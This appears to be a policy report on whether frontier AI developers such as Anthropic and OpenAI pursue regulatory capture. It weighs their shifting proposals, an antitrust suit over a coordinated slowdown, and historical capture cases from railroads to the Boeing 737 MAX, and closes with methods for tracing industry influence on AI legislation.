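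The example depends on customers paying more for a safer product, and it concerns a supplier and its customer, whereas the frontier developers are rivals. Rivals can still face a similar problem. Two laboratories might both prefer to spend three more months on testing, but both release early because each would otherwise lose customers to the other. A binding rule would help them by making both wait. But a cartel helps in the same way when two companies would both like to charge more and find it hard to trust each other to do so.

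Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The collective-action argument depends on that being true, but a cartel would depend on it too, so the terms of the arrangement are more informative than the reasoning behind it. A delay looks like a safety measure if it ends when a model passes an outside test, but much more like a restriction of output if it ends when the companies agree among themselves to end it.

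### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw the licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. Nobody had forced OpenAI to ask for this, and senators remarked on how unusual it was.

By 2025 OpenAI's requests were very different, and it had opposed SB 1047 in the meantime. In March of that year it answered the White House's call for ideas on an AI Action Plan by proposing a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, with relief from state laws. In May, when a senator asked Altman about adopting a European-style system of prior approval in the United States, he said it would be disastrous.

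Altman may have had a narrower licence in mind in 2023, or may have since decided that government would do the job badly. But models became far more capable between the two hearings, which by his 2023 reasoning made a licence more necessary. The politics also changed. Congress was looking for a law to pass in 2023, but by 2025 a new administration was hostile to AI regulation. OpenAI's requests followed the likelihood of a law more closely than they followed the danger, as the first motive in the table predicts.

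Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Amodei warned in 2024 against legislating too early, but the company later supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among them, along with a federal transparency standard. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear and transparency was no longer enough.

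The essay proposes a regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a computing threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei adds that this power should be limited to those four risks, with protection against political favouritism. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November essay that led Sacks to repeat his charge, goes further and asks for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.

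Once the reason for waiting had gone, Anthropic changed its request to something that could stop it from selling its own models, which counts in favour of sincerity. But its commercial position had improved over the same years. Karpf notes that by September it was ahead of OpenAI, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic might therefore have hardened its demands in 2026 because it had become more worried, or because it now had a lead to protect.

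Developers' conduct since September helps a little in working out their motives. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and to share details soon. Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. This is a real burden on the company, but it also has obvious value for its public image. Amodei is open about the benefits of a good reputation. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and he regards this advantage as the way to make other companies copy the practice. Anthropic therefore does not hide its interest in public trust, and that motive can produce useful behaviour as long as outsiders can tell whether a practice is good or merely well advertised.

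### Federal override and liability as the price

A developer that dislikes state laws can offer to accept a federal rule if it displaces them. How good this bargain is for the public depends on how much protection is lost. Suppose state laws give the people they cover 30 units of protection. Replacing those laws with a federal law that provides 20 units would leave these people with ten fewer. If the same federal law set a minimum that states could exceed, the people already covered would lose nothing, and people in states with no such law would gain protection.

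The White House (2026) set out one side's opening terms on 20 March in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and says that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development, though they could still apply general laws, such as those against fraud. It opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. On those terms, developers would be free of state rules on how they build models and would accept little in exchange.

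OpenAI's 2025 submission asked for a version of this trade, with voluntary cooperation on the company's side. Anthropic has refused it, at least in public. Amodei campaigned against a 2025 attempt to stop states regulating AI without a federal law to replace state rules, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's position in November that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. The words "primarily" and "most" leave some room to negotiate, so an adviser should want to know which areas Anthropic would give up.

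Protection from liability can be part of the same deal. The White House framework would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Ball proposes an explicit exchange, in which a developer that opts in to oversight by a government-authorised private body gains protection from tort suits (claims by injured people) over its customers' misuse. Joining would be voluntary, so Ball intends the protection as an incentive. A company's enthusiasm for such a scheme would therefore be weak evidence that it wants to be overseen, since it might want only the protection.

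### The request for room under antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, whatever their reasons. Amodei therefore asked in September for a narrow waiver covering certain safety talks between companies. According to Constantin, Amodei wanted governments to permit the talks but did not insist that governments take part.

According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan also reports that on 18 September four consumers sued those companies and SpaceXAI in California, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. According to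 Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), those allegedly harmed include paying subscribers.

The complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked documents. It treats the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake, and doesn't need to, because sincerity would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

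Critics of the antitrust waiver think that asking for it reveals the developers' real motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. The two requests could be compatible, since companies might need to coordinate while they wait for a law, but the exemption would benefit them immediately and the law might never come.

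The size of the exemption matters more than the fact that companies asked for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If Miller is right, a broad exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. The lawsuit shows that the companies' legal worries were real, but a waiver limited to sharing test results and incident reports, with officials present, would address most of them.

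### Testing the charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied in a public statement a week later that SB 53 exempted smaller developers, and that damaging start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

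The exemption is a good answer to a charge about fixed costs, but the point about customers is weaker. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models, and Anthropic has good reason to want more of them. It might instead want to hold back companies that train competing models, including well-funded newcomers and open-weight developers.

Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) made a fuller case. Erickson observed that Amodei's September essay asked for audits, which a large company can easily afford, but did not mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic far more. That was a sensible thing to check, and Amodei's November essay addressed it. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that regulation should not weaken existing tort liability and that compliance should not protect a company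 from being sued. A company using audits to escape liability would not say this. Amodei may have been responding to critics like Erickson, but his commitment is now public, so it will be easy to see if Anthropic later supports a bill with a liability shield.

Erickson also points out that two early backers of Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have paid for much of the advocacy for AI safety, so in his telling the company's owners fund the movement that demands its regulation. Sacks similarly complained that METR, which Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". These ties are a good reason not to let Anthropic choose its own evaluator. They are less convincing as evidence of a plan to profit from regulation. Tallinn was funding work on the dangers of AI years before Anthropic existed, which suggests that his worries led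 him to invest, rather than the other way round. Amodei's June proposal would also allow a government agency to do the testing, in which case METR would have no part in it.

The rest of the charge concerns the slowdown. A limit on how fast everyone may improve keeps companies in their present order, which benefits the leader, whereas a fixed ceiling on capability binds the leader first and lets others catch up. Amodei's September plan called for limits on the rate of progress, and Anthropic was in the lead. But a slowdown among American developers would let foreign developers gain on them, so it would be a poor way to protect a lead unless something also held foreign developers back. Amodei does want to keep export controls on China. He cites national security, but the controls would also protect Anthropic's lead. A legislator who wants the safety benefit without relying on Anthropic's motives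 could write the limit as a ceiling that rises when models pass independent tests, and see whether Anthropic still supports it.

Some critics think the attention to capture is misplaced. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that big business has no need to capture AI regulations when it is their "father". This is a claim about who wrote the rules, so drafts, amendments and lobbying records are better evidence for it than a chief executive's statements about his intentions.

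## Comparing the proposal with earlier cases of capture

Critics of AI regulation often argue from history. Erickson's column in The Alpena News opens with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk airline (a major national carrier) in 40 years, and suggests that AI is going the same way. The comparison may be right, but industries have turned oversight to their advantage in several ways, and a safeguard against one can be useless against another, so it helps to ask the same questions of each case.

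| Case | What the industry asked for | What the rule said | Who gained | What exposed or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1887–1995 | An end to rate wars, and legal agreements to share traffic | Reasonable, published rates and no traffic-sharing; from 1920, control of entry and minimum rates | Shippers at first, later railroads and established truckers | Bankruptcies in the 1970s; Congress loosened controls in 1980 and abolished the Commission in 1995 |
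| Airlines, 1938–1984 | Protection from ruinous competition | An airline needed the Board's certificate to fly between states | The 16 trunk airlines already flying | Senate hearings and fare experiments in 1975; deregulation in 1978 |
| Tobacco, 2000–2009 | "Reasonable" regulation | New products need approval, most existing ones don't | The public in part, and Philip Morris as market leader | A legal settlement released company documents; the law is still in force |
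| Toys, 2008–2010 | Permission to test in company laboratories | Independent testing, with an exception for "firewalled" company laboratories | Mattel, which owned nine of the first 11 | News reports of an unannounced vote; the exception survived |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2005–2020 | More certification work for manufacturers | Company-appointed employees could act for the regulator | Boeing, until the crashes | Two crashes that killed 346 people; a reform law in 2020 |

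### Railroads: a commission that changed with age

In the 1870s and 1880s American railroads repeatedly cut their rates to take traffic from each other. They tried to stop this with pools, agreements to divide traffic or revenue, but courts would not enforce them and members cheated. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads then sought federal help, and did more than farmers or merchants to bring about regulation. Some railroad men certainly welcomed oversight. According to the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, William H. Vanderbilt, who headed the New York Central, and Chauncey Depew, its attorney, came to support it early. Depew wrote that he had come to think oversight necessary to protect "both the public and the railroads".

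Kolko's critics reply that Congress did not give the railroads what they wanted. The 1887 act creating the Interstate Commerce Commission banned pools. The historian Edward Purcell showed in 1967 that many other businesses had pressed for regulation to protect themselves from the railroads. The public was angry too. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Grover Cleveland (1885–1889, 1893–1897)* describes freight prices that changed quickly and without notice, as railroads charged whatever a given commodity could bear. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Albro Martin argued that the Commission's reluctance to allow rate increases before the First World War starved the railroads of capital.

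The Commission's later record looks more like capture. In 1920 Congress gave the Commission power over minimum rates and the building of new lines, and in 1935 Congress extended that control to trucks, the railroads' new competitors. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto of a bill that let railroads set rates together without breaking antitrust law if the Commission approved the arrangement. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in "The Marasmus of the ICC" (1952) that the Commission had lost its other supporters and depended on the railroads to defend it. Bernstein published his theory of ageing commissions three years later.

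Olney predicted in 1892 that the Commission would lean towards the railroads as it got older. If Martin is right, this was badly wrong for about the first 25 years, and Huntington's evidence suggests that it was fairly accurate after 60. Even then, the railroads gained little from the Commission's favour. It made them keep running loss-making services, several large railroads went bankrupt in the 1970s, and the industry largely supported the 1980 law that freed it from many of the Commission's controls. The case is therefore evidence about what happens decades after an agency is founded. Someone citing it against a new AI agency would do better to ask for a review date than to assume capture from the start.

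### Airlines: control of entry

The airline case is simpler because the Board had direct power over who could compete. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Deregulation and Its Consequences* lists awarding routes and limiting entry into new markets among the Board's functions. The Board also regulated fares. The 1938 act gave certificates to the airlines already in business. A newcomer had to persuade the Board that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. The Board turned down nearly 100 applications before the mid-1970s. It licensed smaller local airlines but kept them off most of the major routes.

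Protection had a respectable purpose at first. According to FindLaw (1998), airlines were a new industry competing with dominant railroads, and many people thought they needed government help to develop. The Library of Congress (2022) quotes a Senate subcommittee's description of the 1930s as a time when competition was "looked upon with suspicion and disfavor". On this reading, the Board carried out the policy Congress had given it, and continued to do so long after the reasons for it had gone. This is one reason Carpenter and Moss find intent so hard to prove here.

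The cost to passengers is easier to establish. In the 1970s, airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the Board's reach, charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines did for similar distances. The regulated airlines did not keep all of the difference as profit. They could not compete on price, so they competed with more frequent flights and better meals, and flew many half-empty planes. An incumbent's modest profits therefore don't prove that a barrier to entry is harmless.

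The Board helped end the regulation it administered. In 1975 it let charter airlines compete with regulated ones and allowed American Airlines to discount fares by up to 45%. The Library of Congress describes these as successful market tests, and congressional leaders followed them with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Most large airlines opposed deregulation, which suggests that they valued the protection regulation gave them. The Board closed at the end of 1984.

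### Tobacco: a rule that suits the market leader

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 they won in the Supreme Court. Philip Morris then began campaigning for the FDA to regulate tobacco. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) gives the best account of why, based on about 3,000 internal documents that the company had to release because of a 1998 settlement between the industry and 46 states.

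Philip Morris tested its public explanation for supporting FDA regulation on 12 focus groups, whose members found business motives more believable than moral ones. It then settled on the need for stability and predictability, and on making sure that only informed adults smoked. In private, a senior vice-president, Steve Parrish, told the board of directors that regulation would help the company to be accepted as a normal business. In a poll the company had paid for, the share of people with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. The company also thought that some regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic Congress would.

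The documents confirm that Philip Morris wanted to gain public trust and avoid a stricter law, two motives that critics also suspect in AI developers. They also show that the company hid its involvement in legislation. Its law firm drafted model bills. Parrish told the *Washington Post* that Philip Morris did not back a bill by Representative Tom Davis, but the company's public relations firm appears to have written talking points and a letter to colleagues for Davis to use.

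Congress passed a law in June 2009. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) set out its main provisions soon afterwards, and they differed a good deal from the company's earlier list.

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | What the 2009 act did |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No power for the FDA to eliminate it | Let the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Required large picture warnings, front and back |
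| "Light" and "ultra light" labels | Keep them | Banned them unless the FDA gives permission |
| Lower-risk products | Judge them by the benefit to an individual smoker | Judge them by the effect on the whole population |
| State law | Keep the federal override on warnings and advertising | Let states restrict marketing, but not set product standards |

Philip Morris lost on several of these points and endorsed the act anyway. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have helped the company, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and Philip Morris was the market leader. The act exempted products already on sale by 15 February 2007 from the approval that new ones need. Limits on advertising also protect the leader, since smaller brands have fewer ways to win over Marlboro smokers. Competitors including Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill. Philip Morris had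 about half of the US cigarette market in both 2009 and 2019, as the theory would predict, though its share might have held up without the law.

Health groups that supported the act believed compromise was the only way to get any federal authority over tobacco. Their case is strong, because the act gave the FDA powers that the Supreme Court had said it lacked. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this looks like weak capture at most. Glantz and colleagues object that the parties had negotiated the basic terms several years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to dominate government, and that the bill's supporters did not ask for more after the 2008 election. Glantz and colleagues also feared that cigarettes would benefit from being "FDA regulated". According to UCSF (2005), Philip Morris's own research had found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that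 cigarettes can be safe.

### Toys: letting the manufacturer do the testing

Mattel, the largest American toy maker, issued six recalls in 2007 covering more than 2 million toys, part of a series of recalls over lead contamination. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring independent laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under. Claims Journal (2009) reports that Mattel pushed hard for an exception and spent more than $1m on lobbying that year. The exception lets a manufacturer's own laboratory count as independent if it is "firewalled" against pressure from the rest of the company.

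Before approving a company's own laboratory, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must find that using it would protect consumers at least as well as using an outside one. The laboratory needs procedures to protect its results from undue influence, to report any attempted interference to the CPSC immediately, and to let staff report it confidentially. *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009) describes how four senior staff members checked seven Mattel laboratories. They read training materials, attendance records, policy manuals, organisation charts and accreditation certificates, and agreed that all seven qualified. They refused two requests to carry out particular tests, at least one because the accreditation papers did not refer properly to the test. The review depended on documents submitted by Mattel, which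 could show that employees had attended a course on undue influence but not whether they would dare to report it.

The CPSC approved the laboratories by three votes to none and issued no press release. The following year it approved four more company laboratories, two of them Mattel's. The trade magazine *In Compliance* put the total number of company laboratories at 11, compared with nearly 250 independent ones. Small manufacturers still had to pay outside laboratories from several hundred to many thousands of dollars for testing. Jill Chuckas, who owned a small business, Crafty Baby, complained to *The Honolulu Advertiser* that Mattel's laboratories "were the ones that didn't catch the problems to begin with".

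Mattel argued that staff working a few feet from the production line could test more often than outsiders. When the CPSC approved its laboratories, the company had gone without a lead recall since 2007. Outside laboratories also have a conflict of interest, because they depend on manufacturers for business, much as credit-rating agencies and auditors depend on the companies they judge. The evidence therefore supports the complaint about unfair competition much better than any claim that toys became less safe. Mattel lobbied for a clause and gained from it, but nobody has shown that the public lost. Congress reduced the unfairness in 2011 by giving very small manufacturers some relief from outside testing, but it left the exception in place.

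### Boeing: delegation for want of expertise

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an aircraft before an airline can fly it, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything. For more than 50 years it has authorised people in the industry to do part of the work. It used to appoint them individually, and each dealt regularly with an FAA contact. A programme created in 2005 allowed manufacturers to appoint and manage them instead. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these "authorised representatives". They dealt with the FAA's specialists through managers.

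The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that about 45 FAA employees oversaw the 1,500 representatives, and that only 24 of the 45 were engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could automatically push its nose down based on a single sensor. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan. Early in development, Boeing also found that one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a result the pilot called catastrophic.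 Federal guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds. Several representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA, since no rule required them to. Another asked in 2016 what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that repeated activation broke no requirement, and the question never reached the FAA.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed with 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

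The evidence points to at least three different problems in what the House Transportation Committee calls regulatory capture. The clearest sign of capture is that FAA managers twice overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee also co-chaired the 2012 committee whose recommendations led the agency to expand delegation. The shortage of engineers is a separate problem that could have produced the same delegation without pressure from Boeing. Concealment is a third problem, and it counts slightly against capture, because Boeing would have had less need to hide MCAS from a regulator it controlled.

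Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. Boeing and the FAA maintain that the certification complied with the regulations. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, under largely the same system. The report argues that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the system was broken. A House Transportation Committee (2020) fact sheet on the reform bill argues instead that relying on a single sensor violated an FAA requirement. The two diagnoses need different remedies, since stricter rules would not help if nobody was enforcing the existing ones.

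In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the aircraft, unions representing its engineers objected to plans to rely more on audits after certification, because they thought these audits were unlikely to find unsafe features. Congress acted only after the crashes, passing a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over whom manufacturers appoint as representatives and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

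### What to look for in an AI proposal

The Boeing case bears most directly on AI because Amodei's June essay took the FAA as its model. His embedded evaluators would work for an outside organisation, which is an important difference from Boeing's representatives, but they too would see a great deal that the government does not. A legislator could require them to report serious concerns directly to officials, even about conduct that breaks no rule, and could bar the developer from removing them. Several of Boeing's representatives noticed the right problems, but they had neither this duty nor this protection.

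The airline case suggests checking whether a licence for AI models would be available to every developer that passes the same safety tests, or would depend on whether the market needs another developer. Erickson fears that an approval process based on model size would stop start-ups. Most start-ups would fall below the threshold, so the process is more likely to stop well-funded newcomers, especially if established developers have a say in whether the regulator approves them.

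Much of the advantage that the tobacco act gave established firms came from its exemption for products on sale before a cut-off date. An AI law that required outside testing for new models and exempted those already on sale would likewise favour whoever was ahead on that date. A short exemption would be a harmless transitional measure, but the tobacco exemption had no expiry date. An antitrust exemption for the slowdown talks could also last for decades, since Congress did not substantially cut back the railroads' 1948 exemption until 1980.

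A bill may also require independent tests and then define "independent" so that a developer's own safety team qualifies, as Mattel's laboratories did. Frontier developers already employ many of the people who know how to test their models, so they could argue for such a clause much as Mattel did, and they might be right. A regulator that accepts the argument should at least repeat some of the tests itself, because it can't tell from training records whether a result is right.

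### Where the comparison breaks down

All five cases involved an agency with legal power over the industry. The United States has no dedicated regulator of AI developers, although Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September to create a cabinet-level one. Without an agency, companies have no long-serving officials to win over, so Bernstein's account of ageing commissions does not yet apply. Companies have more to gain from shaping or preventing the first statute. The chemical and nuclear industries' experience of policing themselves is a closer precedent for the present arrangements.

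An oversight body can be useful without legal powers. In the 1880s, Massachusetts had a railroad commission that could only hold hearings and publicise what it found. The Mises Institute cites a Senate committee's 1887 conclusion that railroads obeyed the commission out of self-interest. Other states had given their commissions power to set rates, and the railroads could see that Massachusetts might do the same if they ignored its commission. AI developers will have a similar reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme only while a binding law seems possible.

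AI also changes much faster than these industries did. The Senate hearings that undermined the Civil Aeronautics Act came 37 years after it passed, and the tobacco act came nine years after Philip Morris changed its position. A leading AI developer could lose its position before a rule designed to protect it took effect, which makes it harder to freeze market shares on purpose. But faster change makes a regulator's shortage of experts a bigger problem. The FAA lost track of one new feature on an aircraft whose basic design dated from 1967, and an AI regulator would have to follow systems that change within months.

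Speed also affects how people would discover that oversight had failed. Two similar crashes within five months made the fault in the 737 MAX hard to ignore, but a dangerous model might cause harm that nobody traces to it. Philip Morris's motives became clear only because a legal settlement made its files public. No comparable archive exists for AI developers, so anyone who claims today to know whether their motives match Philip Morris's is guessing.

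Finally, several governments regulate AI at once. Having more than one regulator has exposed or limited industry influence before. Cheap flights within California showed what the Civil Aeronautics Board was costing passengers elsewhere. China, the EU and Canada all acted against the 737 MAX before the FAA grounded it. Glantz and colleagues note that although the cigarette industry blocked federal action on fire safety, states were able to adopt their own standards because no federal law overrode them. A frontier developer now has to deal with California, New York and the EU, and would find it hard to capture all three.

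This protection is weaker when regulators rely on each other's work, as foreign aviation authorities had relied on the FAA's before the crashes. Companies also understand the value of this protection. In 2000, a Senate draft would have repealed the federal override on cigarette labelling. McDaniel and Malone found that Philip Morris's chief lobbyist, by his own account to colleagues, told Senate staff that the company would do "everything in our power to kill this bill". A federal override for AI would remove California and New York as points of comparison, even if the federal standard were just as strict on paper.

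## Tracing developers' influence on the text of a rule

Even without internal files like Philip Morris's, an adviser can often find out whether a developer asked for a change to an AI rule and whether legislators made it. Legislatures publish their drafts, and many of the companies' letters, meetings and lobbying costs are public. It is much harder to prove that a developer's request caused the change.

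### How to trace a change

The adviser first needs every dated version of the text, including leaked drafts. The changes worth following affect who has to comply, what they must do, who enforces the rule and what the penalties are. The adviser can then compare each change with what companies asked for in letters, consultation responses and meetings. A match is stronger evidence of influence if the request came first, if the new clause repeats its wording, and if nobody else wanted the same thing.

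Measuring a developer's influence requires counting the requests that failed as well as those that succeeded. Suppose a developer asks for ten changes to a rule and gets four. If consumer groups also got about 40% of what they asked for, the developer did no better than they did. If a small-business association had asked for three of the same four changes, only the fourth suggests influence by the developer in particular.

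Legislators also weaken bills to win votes, to avoid losing in court, to match another state's law, or because someone has convinced them that a clause won't work. If a company convinced them and was right, Carpenter and Moss would not call the result capture.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts | What changed, and when | Who wanted the change |
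| Letters and consultation responses | What a company asked for on the record | What it asked for in private, or whether it persuaded anyone |
| Meeting records | Who had access to officials | What they discussed |
| US federal lobbying disclosures | How much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on | Whether it supported or opposed them |
| Election spending | Which candidates a group wanted to win | Whether the money changed the result, or a later vote on a bill |
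| Accounts by people involved | Why officials say they made a change | That the account is complete |

Comparing drafts also misses any influence that came before the first draft. SB 53 requires safety frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written for themselves. The companies had therefore influenced the law before its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, began drafting it. That influence may have been harmless, since a legislator can reasonably copy a sensible practice.

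### Which routes companies use

The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were most concerned about this early kind of influence. Agenda-setting, or steering the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Some interviewees gave companies' voluntary safety policies as an example. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding and access to computing power, and nine mentioned companies' control over information about their own systems.

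These counts show how often informed outsiders thought of a route, not how well it worked. Wei gave the interviewees a table of possible routes, which may have prompted some answers, and recruited some interviewees through personal referrals. The sample included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, when only four experts considered donations and gifts important. The interviewees would probably answer differently after the 2026 elections.

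Abeba Birhane's team at the AI Accountability Lab listed 27 patterns, which it calls mechanisms of capture, and looked for them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. Two people coded each article separately and then resolved their disagreements, finding 249 instances in total. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was companies ignoring or misreading existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

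The list covers lobbying and political contributions, but also sponsoring events and exaggerating what a technology can do, so many of the 249 instances have nothing to do with the wording of a rule. The coders also found the patterns hard to recognise. Before they discussed their differences, they chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. The researchers do not claim that any of this conduct changed a regulation. Their list is more useful for deciding where to look for capture than for measuring how much there is.

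Written comments are easier to study because US agencies publish them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments, then used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. They wanted to test the idea of information capture, in which companies gain control over decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else.

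At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for more than half of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

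Tran and colleagues reasonably conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. But a company's most valuable information is often unpublished, so a comment that relied on it would have no published source to cite. Tran and colleagues also excluded supplementary attachments, and their "business" category covers every kind of company, so the results for frontier developers might differ. Many of the 40 proposals and requests never led to a regulation, so the study can't show whether a comment had any effect.

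Research on other US rules is mixed on that last question. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. An adviser therefore can't assume that a company got the change it wanted just because the agency discussed its comment at length.

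### What changed in the main AI rules

The drafting histories of the best-known AI rules all contain at least one change that developers could be expected to welcome.

| Text | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some drafts treated general-purpose systems as high-risk | Separate duties for general-purpose models |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale discrimination among the risks every signatory had to assess | No longer on that list |
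| California's SB 1047 | A new state agency, and penalties possible before any harm | No new agency, and penalties mostly limited to cases of actual harm or imminent danger |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| New York's RAISE Act | No release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines of up to $10m, then $30m | No such ban; fines of up to $1m, then $3m |
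| US executive order of June 2026 | Government review for 90 days | Government review for up to 30 days |

### The EU's Act and code of practice

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. By 2022, European lawmakers were considering whether to put such systems in the Act's high-risk category, which has some of its heaviest duties. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Billy Perrigo obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and reported on it in *Time* in June 2023. By then, the European Parliament had adopted a text without the broad high-risk classification. It had also dropped a proposed amendment on AI-generated content that OpenAI had objected to.

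OpenAI's requests were specific and came before the text changed, so the company may well have had some influence. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines, and lawmakers had their own reason to change the text, because the Act classified systems by purpose and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. OpenAI also did not escape regulation, since Parliament gave general-purpose models their own set of duties and the final Act kept binding duties for them.

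Those duties survived a proposal by France, Germany and Italy in November 2023 to replace them with codes of conduct written by the companies. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, two of whom independently brought up the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official who had become involved in the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Other interviewees described companies' efforts to raise the computing threshold and widen the exemption for open-source models. One said that in 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the Commission were with industry.

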